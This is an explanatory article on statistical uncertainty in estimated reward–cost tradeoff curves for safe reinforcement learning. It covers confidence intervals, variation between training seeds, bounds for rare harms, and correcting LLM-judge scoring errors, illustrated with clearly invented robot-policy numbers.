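# Statistical uncertainty in estimated safety–performance tradeoff curves

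## What a reward–cost curve is and why every estimate of it is uncertain

A reward–cost curve, or frontier, gives the highest expected reward that any available policy achieves at each permitted level of expected cost. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, so a trained model with fixed parameters is one policy. Cost is a number that counts or weighs the harm in an episode, which is one complete run of the task, such as one trip across a warehouse floor. Engineers use these curves to choose a safety budget, the largest expected cost they will allow in deployment.

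The true curve is unknown, so engineers run a limited number of tests, measure rewards and costs, and draw an estimated curve through the results. This is good enough for a rough idea of the tradeoff, but it may not show whether a policy someone wants to deploy meets the cost limit if its estimated cost is close to that limit. This will happen often, because a policy that earns as much reward as possible under a cost limit tends to have a cost near the limit.

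### The constrained decision problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state $s$, the policy $\pi$ picks an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The step brings a reward $r(s,a)$ and, on a separate account, a cost $c(s,a)$. Summing each over the $T$ steps of an episode, and averaging over all the episodes that might happen, gives the expected reward and the expected cost:

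$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The problem is to find the policy with the highest $J_R(\pi)$ among those with $J_C(\pi)\le d$, where $d$ is the safety budget. The reward–cost curve is the solution for every budget at once:

$$R^*(d)=\max_{\pi:\;J_C(\pi)\le d} J_R(\pi).$$

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, with episodes of fixed length and a bounded cost per step. It writes expected cost as a function of both the policy and the true dynamics of the world, and treats the dynamics as unknown. Estimates of $J_C(\pi)$ are uncertain because an engineer who doesn't know the transition probabilities has to run the policy and average the observed costs, whereas knowing them all would in principle allow $J_C(\pi)$ to be computed to any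 accuracy.

Other formulations discount later steps, so that harm late in an episode counts for less. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, defines the problem using discounted cost but reports undiscounted episode totals, averaged over 128 evaluation episodes, against a budget of 25. A policy can meet a limit on discounted cost and still exceed the same limit on the undiscounted total.

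The constraint also applies only to the average cost across episodes. A policy meets a budget of 25 if one episode in four costs 60 and the other three cost 12 each, since the mean is 24. Some formulations are stricter, including ones that limit every step, but Tomilin and colleagues describe the expected-cost constraint as the most widely adopted in the field.

A designer can state the requirement directly by setting a budget for the cost. Another approach is to subtract some multiple of the cost from the reward and maximise the difference. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) object in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this multiple has no straightforward relation to the resulting cost, so the designer ends up tuning it by trial and error.

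### The shape of the true curve

The true curve never falls as the budget rises. Every policy that meets a budget of 20 also meets a budget of 25, so the best reward at 25 is at least as high as the best at 20. The curve can go flat, however. On two of the eight tasks in *CRAX*, at the easiest level, even an algorithm that ignored costs finished below the budget of 25, so loosening the budget further would gain nothing.

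The curve is also concave if we further assume that the operator may choose between policies at random. Concave means that each further unit of permitted cost adds at most as much reward as the unit before it. Suppose the operator tosses a biased coin before each episode and runs policy $\pi_1$ with probability $\mu$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise for the whole episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) calls this a "mixed policy", and Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) enlarge their set of policies in the same way in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*. The mixture's expected cost and expected reward are weighted averages of those of the two policies.

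Now let $\pi_1$ be the best policy at budget $d_1$ and $\pi_2$ the best at budget $d_2$. The mixture has an expected cost of at most $\mu d_1+(1-\mu)d_2$, so it is one of the candidates at that intermediate budget, and therefore

$$R^*\big(\mu d_1+(1-\mu)d_2\big)\;\ge\;\mu R^*(d_1)+(1-\mu)R^*(d_2).$$

The curve lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points. Paternain and colleagues get the same result without the coin toss at the start. They describe each policy by how often it visits each state–action pair, and show that any average of these descriptions also describes a policy. This gives a single policy that randomises its actions as it runs.

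An operator or regulator might well refuse to allow mixing. Tossing a fair coin between a policy with expected cost 10 and one with expected cost 40 satisfies a budget of 25, but half of all episodes then run the second policy, which is over budget and would not have been approved alone. If mixing is ruled out and only a few policies exist, the curve becomes a staircase, which still never falls as the budget grows but is no longer concave.

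Measured curves follow the theory only roughly. *CRAX* tested one algorithm with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and tightening the budget by 10 lost substantially more reward than loosening it by 10 gained, as concavity predicts. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated curves for eight simulated tasks. Each curve comes from policies trained at 25 fixed penalties on cost, with ten training runs per penalty that differed only in their random numbers. On a task where a robot circles inside a boundary, the curve climbs steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then flattens. For a one-legged hopping robot, it is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

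The last of these is not concave. A perfect optimiser with a fixed penalty could not have produced it, so part of the shape probably comes from noise or from training runs that stopped short of the best policy. In two of the eight tasks, the measured reward dips slightly as the cost rises, which Spoor and colleagues think may be an effect of smoothing over very variable runs. When an estimated curve has a shape that the true curve cannot have, an engineer can use the discrepancy as a warning about the size of the error.

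### The slope as a price

The slope of the curve is the extra reward per unit of extra permitted cost. Economists call this a shadow price. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* illustrate it with a firm that makes goods from raw materials. The most the firm would pay for one more unit of a material is the extra profit from that unit. In a reward–cost curve, permitted harm corresponds to the raw material and reward to the profit.

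The link to the constrained problem runs through the Lagrangian, which charges a price $\lambda\ge 0$ for every unit of cost above the budget and pays the same price for every unit below it:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Paternain and colleagues prove that the constrained problem has no duality gap, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy has a cost strictly below the budget. Concretely, some price $\lambda^*$, the Lagrange multiplier, makes the highest achievable value of $L$ equal to $R^*(d)$. Take any other budget $d'$ and any policy $\pi$ that meets it. The value of $L$ for this policy cannot exceed the highest value, so

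$$J_R(\pi)\;\le\;R^*(d)+\lambda^*\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)\;\le\;R^*(d)+\lambda^*(d'-d).$$

This also holds for the best policy at $d'$, so a line with slope $\lambda^*$ through the point at $d$ never passes below the curve. The proof of a proposition in *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) contains the same inequality with the signs reversed, because its constraints set a minimum instead of a maximum. Where the curve is smooth at $d$, $\lambda^*$ is therefore its slope there. At a corner, several values of $\lambda^*$ satisfy the inequality. Where the budget does not bind, as in the two *CRAX* tasks above, $\lambda^*$ is zero.

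The slope is perhaps the most useful feature of the curve for someone who sets a budget, since it shows how much reward is lost by tightening the budget by one unit. It is also harder to estimate than any single point, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain measurements.

### Five invented robot policies

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A team has trained five candidate policies for a robot, A to E, and tests each on 100 episodes of 100 steps. The cost of an episode lies between 0 and 100. The standard deviation between episodes is 20 for cost and 5 for reward. The safety budget is 25.

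| Policy (invented) | Estimated cost | 95% interval for cost | Estimated reward | 95% interval for reward | Extra reward per unit of extra cost, from the policy above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5.1 to 12.9 | 10 | 9.0 to 11.0 | – |
| B | 14 | 10.1 to 17.9 | 14 | 13.0 to 15.0 | 0.8 |
| C | 19 | 15.1 to 22.9 | 17 | 16.0 to 18.0 | 0.6 |
| D | 24 | 20.1 to 27.9 | 19 | 18.0 to 20.0 | 0.4 |
| E | 29 | 25.1 to 32.9 | 20 | 19.0 to 21.0 | 0.2 |

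Taken at face value, the estimates fit the theory, which requires reward to rise with cost and the slope to shrink, here from 0.8 to 0.2. With mixing, the team could use the budget exactly by running D in 80% of episodes and E in 20%, for an estimated cost of 25 and an estimated reward of 19.2. Without mixing, D is the best policy by these estimates.

Reading the intervals takes four terms from statistics.

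The *standard error* is the typical size of the sampling error in an estimated average. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of episodes. Here it is 20/√100 = 2 for cost and 5/√100 = 0.5 for reward. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes.

A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, wide enough to contain the true value in a stated share of repeated tests. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the interval for the cost of D is 24 ± 3.9.

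*Coverage* is the share of repeated tests whose interval contains the true value. If the team repeated its test of D a thousand times and computed a new interval each time, about 950 should contain D's true cost. The 95% describes the procedure, because any one interval either contains the true cost or doesn't.

*Bias* is the part of the error that remains after averaging over many repetitions of the test. If the robot's sensors miss 2 units of cost per episode, the estimates for D will centre on a value 2 below the truth however long the team tests. Coverage then drops from 95% to about 83%. More data lowers coverage further. With 1,600 episodes, the standard error falls to 0.5 and the interval narrows around the wrong value, so it contains the true cost only about 2% of the time.

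Even if the estimates are unbiased, the team can't be sure that D meets the budget of 25. Its estimated cost is 24, but 100 episodes locate the cost only to within about 4 either way, so the true cost could easily be 22 or 27. If it were 27, a test of this size would still produce an estimate of 25 or less about one time in six. The neighbouring policies are easier to judge, because the whole interval for C lies under the budget and the whole interval for E lies over it, though barely. Rejecting D in favour of C gives up about 2 units of reward, while accepting D may break the budget. The estimate alone does not settle which mistake is worse, because that depends on the rule for choosing a budget under uncertainty.

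Something similar happens in published results. Spoor and colleagues compared three ways of setting the penalty on cost, using a task where a simulated robot presses buttons and the cost limit is 25. One method averaged a cost of 24.85 over ten training runs and had the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. Another averaged 26.73 and failed to meet it. The standard deviation between runs was 8.39 for the first method and 2.30 for the second, so the standard errors were roughly 2.7 and 0.7. The two averages differ by 1.9, less than the standard error of the difference, and the first method was only 0.15 below the limit. Ten more runs could plausibly have reversed which of the two met the limit.

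The ± 3.9 for D covers only the sampling error from using 100 test episodes, and only for that one policy. A band that covers the whole curve at once has to be wider. Further error comes from variation between training runs, mistakes in scoring harm, off-policy evaluation, distribution shift between test and deployment, and the selection and smoothing that turn separate points into a curve.

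## Variation between test episodes and between training runs

In the invented robot example, the interval of ± 3.9 around the cost of policy D describes only the uncertainty in D's average cost over an endless supply of episodes like those in the test. A reader may instead want to know what cost to expect if the team trained D again from scratch with the same settings, or if D ran in warehouses with other floor plans. These questions need different error bars because different things vary in each.

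| Question | What would change if someone repeated the study | What the sample size counts |
|---|---|---|
| How good is this trained policy? | The test episodes | Episodes |
| How good is this training method? | The training runs, and the episodes within them | Training runs |
| How good is it on tasks of this kind? | The tasks as well | Tasks |

A team about to deploy the exact network it tested needs only the interval over episodes, because the results of other training runs don't affect that network. A researcher who claims that one training method has a better reward–cost curve than another must also account for variation between training runs. For example, the curves of Spoor and colleagues combine ten runs at each penalty, so they describe a method and may not pass through the results of any single policy.

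### More episodes cannot replace more training runs

Two training runs with identical settings produce different policies because training uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights and choose exploratory actions. Researchers fix these numbers with a seed, the starting value of the random number generator, and often call the run itself a seed.

Suppose a researcher trains $S$ seeds and tests each one for $n$ episodes. The average cost of one policy over its $n$ episodes can differ from the method's overall mean for two reasons. The policy may be better or worse than most, with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$, and its test episodes may have been lucky or unlucky, with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}/n$. Averaging over $S$ independent seeds divides both by $S$:

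$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{S\,n}.$$

Testing for longer shrinks only the term that contains $n$. Suppose the standard deviation between runs of D's training method is 6, alongside the 20 between episodes. Testing one seed for 100 episodes then gives a standard error of 6.3 for the method's mean cost. Testing the same seed for 10,000 episodes reduces it only to 6.0, while spreading the original 100 episodes over ten seeds, ten episodes each, reduces it to 2.8. A team with one seed also cannot estimate the variation between runs, so it might report the standard error of 2 from its 100 episodes without noticing that it is too small.

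*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) derives this formula and measures both variances on five simulated control tasks, using ten training runs and ten episodes per run. When the task was to make a two-legged figure walk, the variance between runs was about 40 times the variance between episodes, so extra episodes would barely reduce the standard error. When the task was to make an arm reach towards a target, the variance between episodes was five times the variance between runs. Even there, going from ten to 100 episodes per run would shrink the standard error by only about 16%, while using ten times as many runs would shrink it by 68%.

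Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, reached a similar result when comparing agents with and without memory in a small grid world. He trained each agent with 30 seeds, then tested every saved policy three more times with new random numbers. Detecting a true gap of five percentage points in success would take 43 seeds with one evaluation per run, and still 36 with three. Training runs also vary for language models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed, and found that the variation from training was roughly twice the sampling error usually quoted.

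Pooling all the episodes and treating them as independent is an easy mistake that understates the standard error. With ten seeds and 1,000 episodes each, the invented numbers give a correct standard error of 1.9, but treating the 10,000 episodes as one sample would give 0.2. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same design but calculates its intervals from one summary per seed. It also reports the lowest safety rate of any seed, which an average would not show.

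The episodes of one policy may not be independent either, particularly on real hardware, where lighting or wear can affect a whole session. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a low-cost robot arm, found that the same saved policy scored differently when retested. For one type of policy, results varied between blocks of episodes three times more than independent draws would. In such cases, dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of episodes gives too small a standard error. It would be better to spread the tests over several sessions and compare the session averages.

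### Standard deviations and confidence intervals

Papers often report results as a mean "±" some number, which may be the standard deviation across seeds or the half-width of a confidence interval. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains that the standard deviation measures variability across runs, while the confidence interval measures uncertainty about their mean. Adding seeds narrows the interval and makes the estimate of the standard deviation more accurate, but doesn't systematically reduce the standard deviation.

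In an invented example, ten training runs of the robot have a mean cost of 22 and a standard deviation of 6, and the team tested each run for long enough to ignore the episode noise. The 95% interval for the method's mean cost is about 22 ± 4.3, while the 95% prediction interval for the next run's cost is much wider, at about 22 ± 14. With 100 runs and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval for the mean would narrow to about 22 ± 1.2, and the team could be confident that the method meets the budget of 25 on average. But if the costs of the runs follow a normal distribution, about 31% of the policies would still be over budget. Anyone who plans to retrain and deploy the resulting policy should therefore focus mostly on the spread between runs, and should also test the new policy.

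*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends reporting standard deviations or tolerance intervals (ranges meant to contain a stated share of all runs) when the behaviour of individual agents matters. It advises against reporting standard errors at all, since one standard error to each side amounts to a confidence interval with low confidence.

### How many runs are enough

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Henderson and colleagues (2018) changed only an algorithm's random seeds and got learning curves that did not overlap. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) then showed that with five runs per task on a set of Atari games, a change with no real effect looked like an improvement in about half of all comparisons. They proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging.

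That is a sensible way to compare typical performance, but I would be wary of using it for cost, because the worst quarter of runs may contain the ones that matter.

*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* avoids the interquartile mean because that measure discards the outlying runs, which the paper studies. The textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adding tail measures, such as the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes, for safety-critical tasks.

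Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly intervals narrow in safe reinforcement learning. They trained eight baseline algorithms on the eight tasks at the easiest level of *CRAX*, with 20 seeds each, and estimated the final reward and cost of every run from 128 episodes. They expressed the half-width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the mean and averaged that percentage over the algorithms and over reward and cost.

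| Training seeds | Half-width of the 95% interval, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | about 5% on the easiest tasks, about 30% on the hardest |

The drop from two seeds to three is steeper than the 73% predicted by the square-root rule. This is probably because two runs give a very imprecise estimate of the spread between runs, so a proper interval has to be wider. For normally distributed results, the interval extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the mean with two runs, 4.3 with three and 2.8 with five, compared with 1.96 for a large sample.

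Tomilin and colleagues conclude that using more than five seeds helps little on most tasks, and they use ten for their main results. How many seeds are enough depends on the decision. If the 22% applied to cost alone, a method with a mean cost of 25 would have an interval of about ± 5.5 at five seeds, which is wider than the gap between neighbouring policies in the robot example. On the hardest tasks, the agent sometimes fails to learn anything useful, and a few such runs keep the interval wide. The paper's main text gives 30% for these tasks at 20 seeds, but its appendix gives 30% at ten.

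A narrow interval can also be wrong. On two of the tasks, reaching with an arm and pushing a block, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 varied more. A reader could not have known this from the three-seed interval. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, checked how often 95% intervals contain the true value when researchers construct them by bootstrapping, which means resampling the observed runs many times. In its experiments, the intervals contained the true value too rarely with fewer than about 100 seeds per algorithm and task. This threshold is much higher than five or ten seeds, but it concerns whether the intervals were right, while Tomilin and colleagues looked at how wide they were.

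Pass-or-fail results require even more runs. Reveron-Fonseca also scored each run by whether it had "acquired" the task, defined as its success passing a threshold at two consecutive checks. About 76% of the variation in this result was evaluation noise, and replaying the saved policies changed it for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Detecting a ten-point difference took 93 seeds using the pass-or-fail result and 11 using the success rate. "Cost below 25" is also a pass-or-fail result, so a table of how often each method was safe loses much of the information in the measured costs.

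### Variation between tasks

How well a policy's results predict its performance on other tasks depends partly on which tasks were tested, and more seeds do not reduce this uncertainty. Reveron-Fonseca tested every agent on the same 64 maps, and some maps were harder for all of them. A claim about new maps therefore needs an extra variance term, $\sigma^2_{\text{map}}/M$ for $M$ maps. For the agent without memory, the published variance of 0.091 between maps gives a 95% interval of about ± 7.4 percentage points from this term alone. Even with unlimited seeds, an interval of ± 5 points would require about 140 maps.

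An interval computed by resampling test tasks can also leave out the variation between training runs. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) studied policies that adapt to an unseen task from their own history, without changing their weights. They compared a baseline with a version that makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. They trained three seeds of each and ran 15 deployments on every test task. They resampled the test tasks 10,000 times to get an interval for the difference in cost, and reported each seed's results separately.

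In a grid world with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles, the adjusted policy's average cost per episode was 0.40 lower, and the interval over tasks excluded zero. The differences for the three seeds were −0.57, +0.09 and −0.73, so the adjusted policy had a higher cost in one of the three. An interval based on these three numbers runs from about −1.5 to +0.7. The data give good evidence that these three pairs of trained policies differ on average across tasks of this kind, but much weaker evidence that the method would reduce cost in new training runs. On a navigation task with a simulated car, the three differences were −2.60, −3.79 and −2.52, and the interval over seeds also excluded zero.

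### Rare and skewed costs

Standard errors are unreliable when harm is rare. If a robot has no collisions in 100 episodes, the sample standard deviation is zero, and the usual formula gives an interval of zero width around a collision rate of zero. That interval is too narrow, because a robot that collides once in 1,000 episodes would still complete 100 episodes without a collision about 90% of the time.

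A better method is to ask which collision rates could plausibly have produced a clean test. If collisions happen independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper 95% limit:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, since $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. For 100 clean episodes, the limit is about 3%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) as the seminal discussion of how to interpret zero counts. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 299 clean trials for a limit below 1% and 2,995 for a limit below 0.1%. These figures assume that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate.

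The same calculation applies to training runs. If all ten runs of a method meet the budget, up to 26% of future runs might still exceed it. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives an interval of 0 to 7.1% for an outcome that none of its 50 seeds showed. The upper limit is slightly above 3/50, or 6%, because the paper uses a two-sided interval and a different formula.

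A zero count is most useful when the evaluator has decided beforehand what rate would be acceptable. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation protocol, converts zero false admissions among 20 components into an upper limit of 13.9% on the false admission rate, and compares it with a tolerance of 20% set in advance. The same result would have failed against a tolerance of 10%. However, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that below a certain harm rate, which depends on the largest number of trials the evaluator can run, a result of zero harms cannot be informative evidence of safety.

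Costs that are usually moderate but occasionally much higher cause similar trouble. Suppose a policy has a cost of 24.5 in 99% of episodes and 100 in the rest. Its expected cost is 25.3, just over the budget. In 37% of tests with 100 episodes, the cost of 100 never appears, so the team sees an average of 24.5 with no variation and wrongly approves the policy, even though the test's nominal error rate is 5%.

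Real policies can differ in this way while having similar averages. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, Kwon and colleagues found that their adjusted policy exceeded its budget in 18% of episodes, against 36% for the baseline. But its violations were larger, averaging about 12 over budget against 6, so the mean excess across all episodes was about 2.2 for both policies. Fewer but larger violations probably also make the mean cost harder to estimate from a short test.

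One response is to use a bound that holds for any distribution of costs within a known range. Hoeffding's inequality states that for $n$ independent episodes with costs between 0 and $B$, the true mean exceeds the estimate by more than $t$ with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2/B^2}$. Setting this probability to 5% gives a margin of

$$t=B\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

For the robot, with costs up to 100 and 100 episodes, this is 12.2. The margin from the normal distribution is 1.645 standard errors, or 3.3. (The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only underestimates of cost matter here, so the whole 5% goes on one side.)

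| Policy (invented) | Estimated cost | Upper limit, normal | Upper limit, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 12.3 | 21.2 |
| B | 14 | 17.3 | 26.2 |
| C | 19 | 22.3 | 31.2 |
| D | 24 | 27.3 | 36.2 |
| E | 29 | 32.3 | 41.2 |

With a budget of 25, A, B and C pass under the normal margin, but only A passes under Hoeffding's. Choosing A over C gives up an estimated 7 of 17 units of reward, a large loss for the sake of statistical caution. Hoeffding's margin is this wide because it allows for the worst possible distribution, in which every episode has a cost of either 0 or 100. If the estimates stayed the same, C would need 417 episodes to pass under Hoeffding's inequality, and D would need about 15,000, compared with about 1,100 under the normal approximation. The normal margin seems reasonable when costs are not very skewed and the test contains plenty of costly episodes. When a single bad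 episode could dominate the average, the team can't really tell from the test itself whether the normal approximation is reasonable.

### Testing policies on the same episodes

Comparisons between policies can be much more precise than the separate intervals suggest. Suppose the team tests C and D on the same 100 episodes, with the same floor plans, loads and pedestrians. A crowded floor will raise the cost of both, and the effect largely cancels when the team subtracts one cost from the other. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two policies' costs across episodes, the standard error of the difference is

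$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar C_D-\bar C_C)=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_D^2+\sigma_C^2-2\rho\,\sigma_D\sigma_C}{n}}.$$

With separate episodes, $\rho$ is zero and the standard error is 2.83. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 1.26. The 95% interval for the estimated difference of 5 then narrows from ± 5.5 to ± 2.5, so the team can be confident that D has a higher cost than C. Separate tests would need five times as many episodes to reach the same precision. The correlation improves the estimate of the curve's slope, which depends on differences, but it doesn't help the team determine whether D meets the budget, because the interval for D's own cost is still ± 3.9.

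Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) notes that the gain depends on positive correlation, and that with zero correlation pairing does no better than independent tests. Using the same seed may not be enough to create the correlation. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains that a generator produces its numbers in order, so if one policy triggers an extra random event, every later event receives a different number. In the robot example, a pedestrian who would have crossed in front of both robots might then cross in front of only one. Tying each random number to a particular event prevents this.

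Pairing by training seed seems to help less. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* compared runs that shared their initial weights and early experience but otherwise used different random numbers, and found correlations near zero. Reveron-Fonseca paired his two types of agent by seed, but the published figures suggest that the gap between paired runs varied about as much as it would have for unrelated runs. Testing both agents on the same maps did help, because map difficulty affects both and cancels out in the comparison.

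### Errors in reward and cost together

Each test episode yields both a reward and a cost, so the errors in the two averages are usually correlated. In some tasks the correlation is positive. For example, when a delivery robot happens to drive fast in an episode, it delivers more and has more near misses. The correlation can also be negative, for instance if a collision adds cost and ends the delivery.

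The uncertainty region around a point on the estimated curve is therefore an ellipse, which tilts upwards when the correlation is positive and downwards when it is negative. For D, with standard errors of 2 for cost and 0.5 for reward, a 95% ellipse extends 4.9 to each side in cost and 1.2 in reward. It extends further than the separate 95% intervals (3.9 and 1.0 to each side) because it has to contain both true values at once.

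The tilt affects how wrong the curve looks. Between C and D, the invented curve rises by 0.4 units of reward per unit of cost. With a correlation of +0.6, errors tend to move D along this line, and its typical vertical distance from the line is 0.64. With a correlation of −0.6, errors tend to move D away from the line, and the distance is 1.17. The separate intervals for reward and cost are identical in the two cases, so readers can't tell from them which case applies. Teams should therefore report the correlation as well.

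## Errors in how harm is scored

The margins calculated so far assume that the team can measure the cost of an episode without error. That is reasonable if cost is a count of collisions from a bumper sensor. With a language model, someone or something has to decide whether each output is harmful: a human rater, a classifier, a cost model trained on human preferences, or a second language model with grading instructions (an LLM judge). All of them make mistakes, so the estimated curve shows the cost that the scorer assigned, which may differ from the cost that the policy caused.

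A *false alarm* is a harmless output that the judge flags, and a *miss* is a harmful output that it passes. Suppose 2% of an assistant's outputs are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 3% of harmless ones. Out of 2,000 outputs, it flags 36 of the 40 harmful ones and about 59 of the 1,960 harmless ones. The observed harm rate is therefore about 95 in 2,000, or 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. Most of the flags are false alarms, despite the low false-alarm rate, because harmless outputs are far more common than harmful ones.

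This error is a bias, so scoring more outputs doesn't remove it. Going from 2,000 outputs to 200,000 only narrows the usual 95% interval from 4.7% ± 0.9 to 4.7% ± 0.1. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge with error rates of 10% and 30%. Intervals based on its raw scores almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the two errors cancelled. The invented judge's errors cancel at a true harm rate of 23%, and it overstates harm below that rate and understates it above.

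Adding more judges may not help either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges against human labels, found types of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards to the true rate. Let $\theta$ be the true harm rate, $h$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The observed rate $p$ combines correct flags and false alarms:

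$$p=h\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p-f}{h-f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. In the invented example, it gives the true rate, (4.74 − 3)/(90 − 3) = 2%.

In practice, the team has to estimate $h$ and $f$ from outputs that humans have labelled, and errors in those estimates carry over to the corrected rate. With $n$ judged outputs, $m_0$ labelled harmless outputs and $m_1$ labelled harmful ones, the variance given by Lee and colleagues is

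$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{(h-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{h(1-h)}{m_1}\right].$$

Scoring 2,000 outputs contributes a standard error of about 0.55 percentage points. Measuring the false-alarm rate on 200 harmless outputs contributes about 1.4 points, and measuring the detection rate on 50 harmful ones contributes only 0.1. The combined standard error is about 1.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from zero to almost 5%. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go to harmless outputs. Labelling about 1,240 of them would reduce the error from the false-alarm rate to 0.55 points, the same as the error from scoring.

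The corrected rate is negative whenever the observed rate is below the estimated false-alarm rate. With an observed rate of 4.7%, this happens if the judge flags ten or more of the 200 harmless outputs, which has a probability of about 8%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports negative corrected rates for a judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, only three labels were available to estimate one of the error rates, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

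*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative corrected estimates to zero and uses the bootstrap to include the judge's error in the interval. Each of 10,000 rounds resamples the papers under study, draws new values for the judge's two error rates, and applies the correction again. This seems a sensible default, although it assumes the judge's error rates are the same for all items.

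### When the judge's errors depend on the policy

If the judge has the same error rates on every policy, measured harm is a linear function of true harm, so the estimated curve shifts and shrinks horizontally but keeps its general shape. If the error rates differ between cautious and permissive policies, the curve bends.

The invented robot can illustrate this. Suppose its cost is the number of steps out of 100 that a video classifier labels harmful. This illustration treats the costs and rewards given earlier for the five policies as the true ones and ignores sampling error. "Same errors" means 90% detection and 3% false alarms for all five. In the next case, the false-alarm rate falls in equal steps from 11% for A to 3% for E. In the last, false alarms stay at 3% but detection falls in equal steps from 90% for A to 60% for E.

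| Policy (invented) | Reward | True cost | Measured cost, same errors | Measured cost, more false alarms on cautious policies | Measured cost, more misses on permissive policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 10.8 | 18.1 | 10.8 |
| B | 14 | 14 | 15.2 | 20.3 | 14.1 |
| C | 17 | 19 | 19.5 | 22.8 | 16.7 |
| D | 19 | 24 | 23.9 | 25.4 | 18.5 |
| E | 20 | 29 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 19.5 |

If the error rates are the same for every policy, every slope is 15% too steep, but the team still makes the right choice at a budget of 25. Extra false alarms on cautious policies make caution look less effective than it is. The slope from A to B appears to be 1.8 instead of 0.8, and D appears to exceed the budget. Extra misses on permissive policies are more dangerous. E appears to be well within the budget when its true harm is 29. The curve also looks nearly straight, with a slope of around 1 throughout,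 so the team can't see that reward rises more slowly as harm increases.

Both patterns are plausible for language models. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that process audio, compared an LLM judge with human raters on 500 outputs and found 43 false alarms and three misses. In every false alarm, the model had refused the request and then added harmless text on the same subject, such as advice on prevention. A cautious policy will probably produce more text of this kind. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing the style of the outputs could raise a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset.

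*A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that a judge's accuracy depends on the model under test. On direct harmful requests, one judge was right for 45% of outputs from one model and 58% from another, in a sample balanced between harmful and harmless outputs. The judge is probably more accurate in ordinary use, because humans labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged. For the same reason, the audit can't measure how often judges miss harmful outputs. It corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of flags that are right. In the invented assistant example, this correction would give 1.8%, because it removes the false alarms but doesn't add the four misses.

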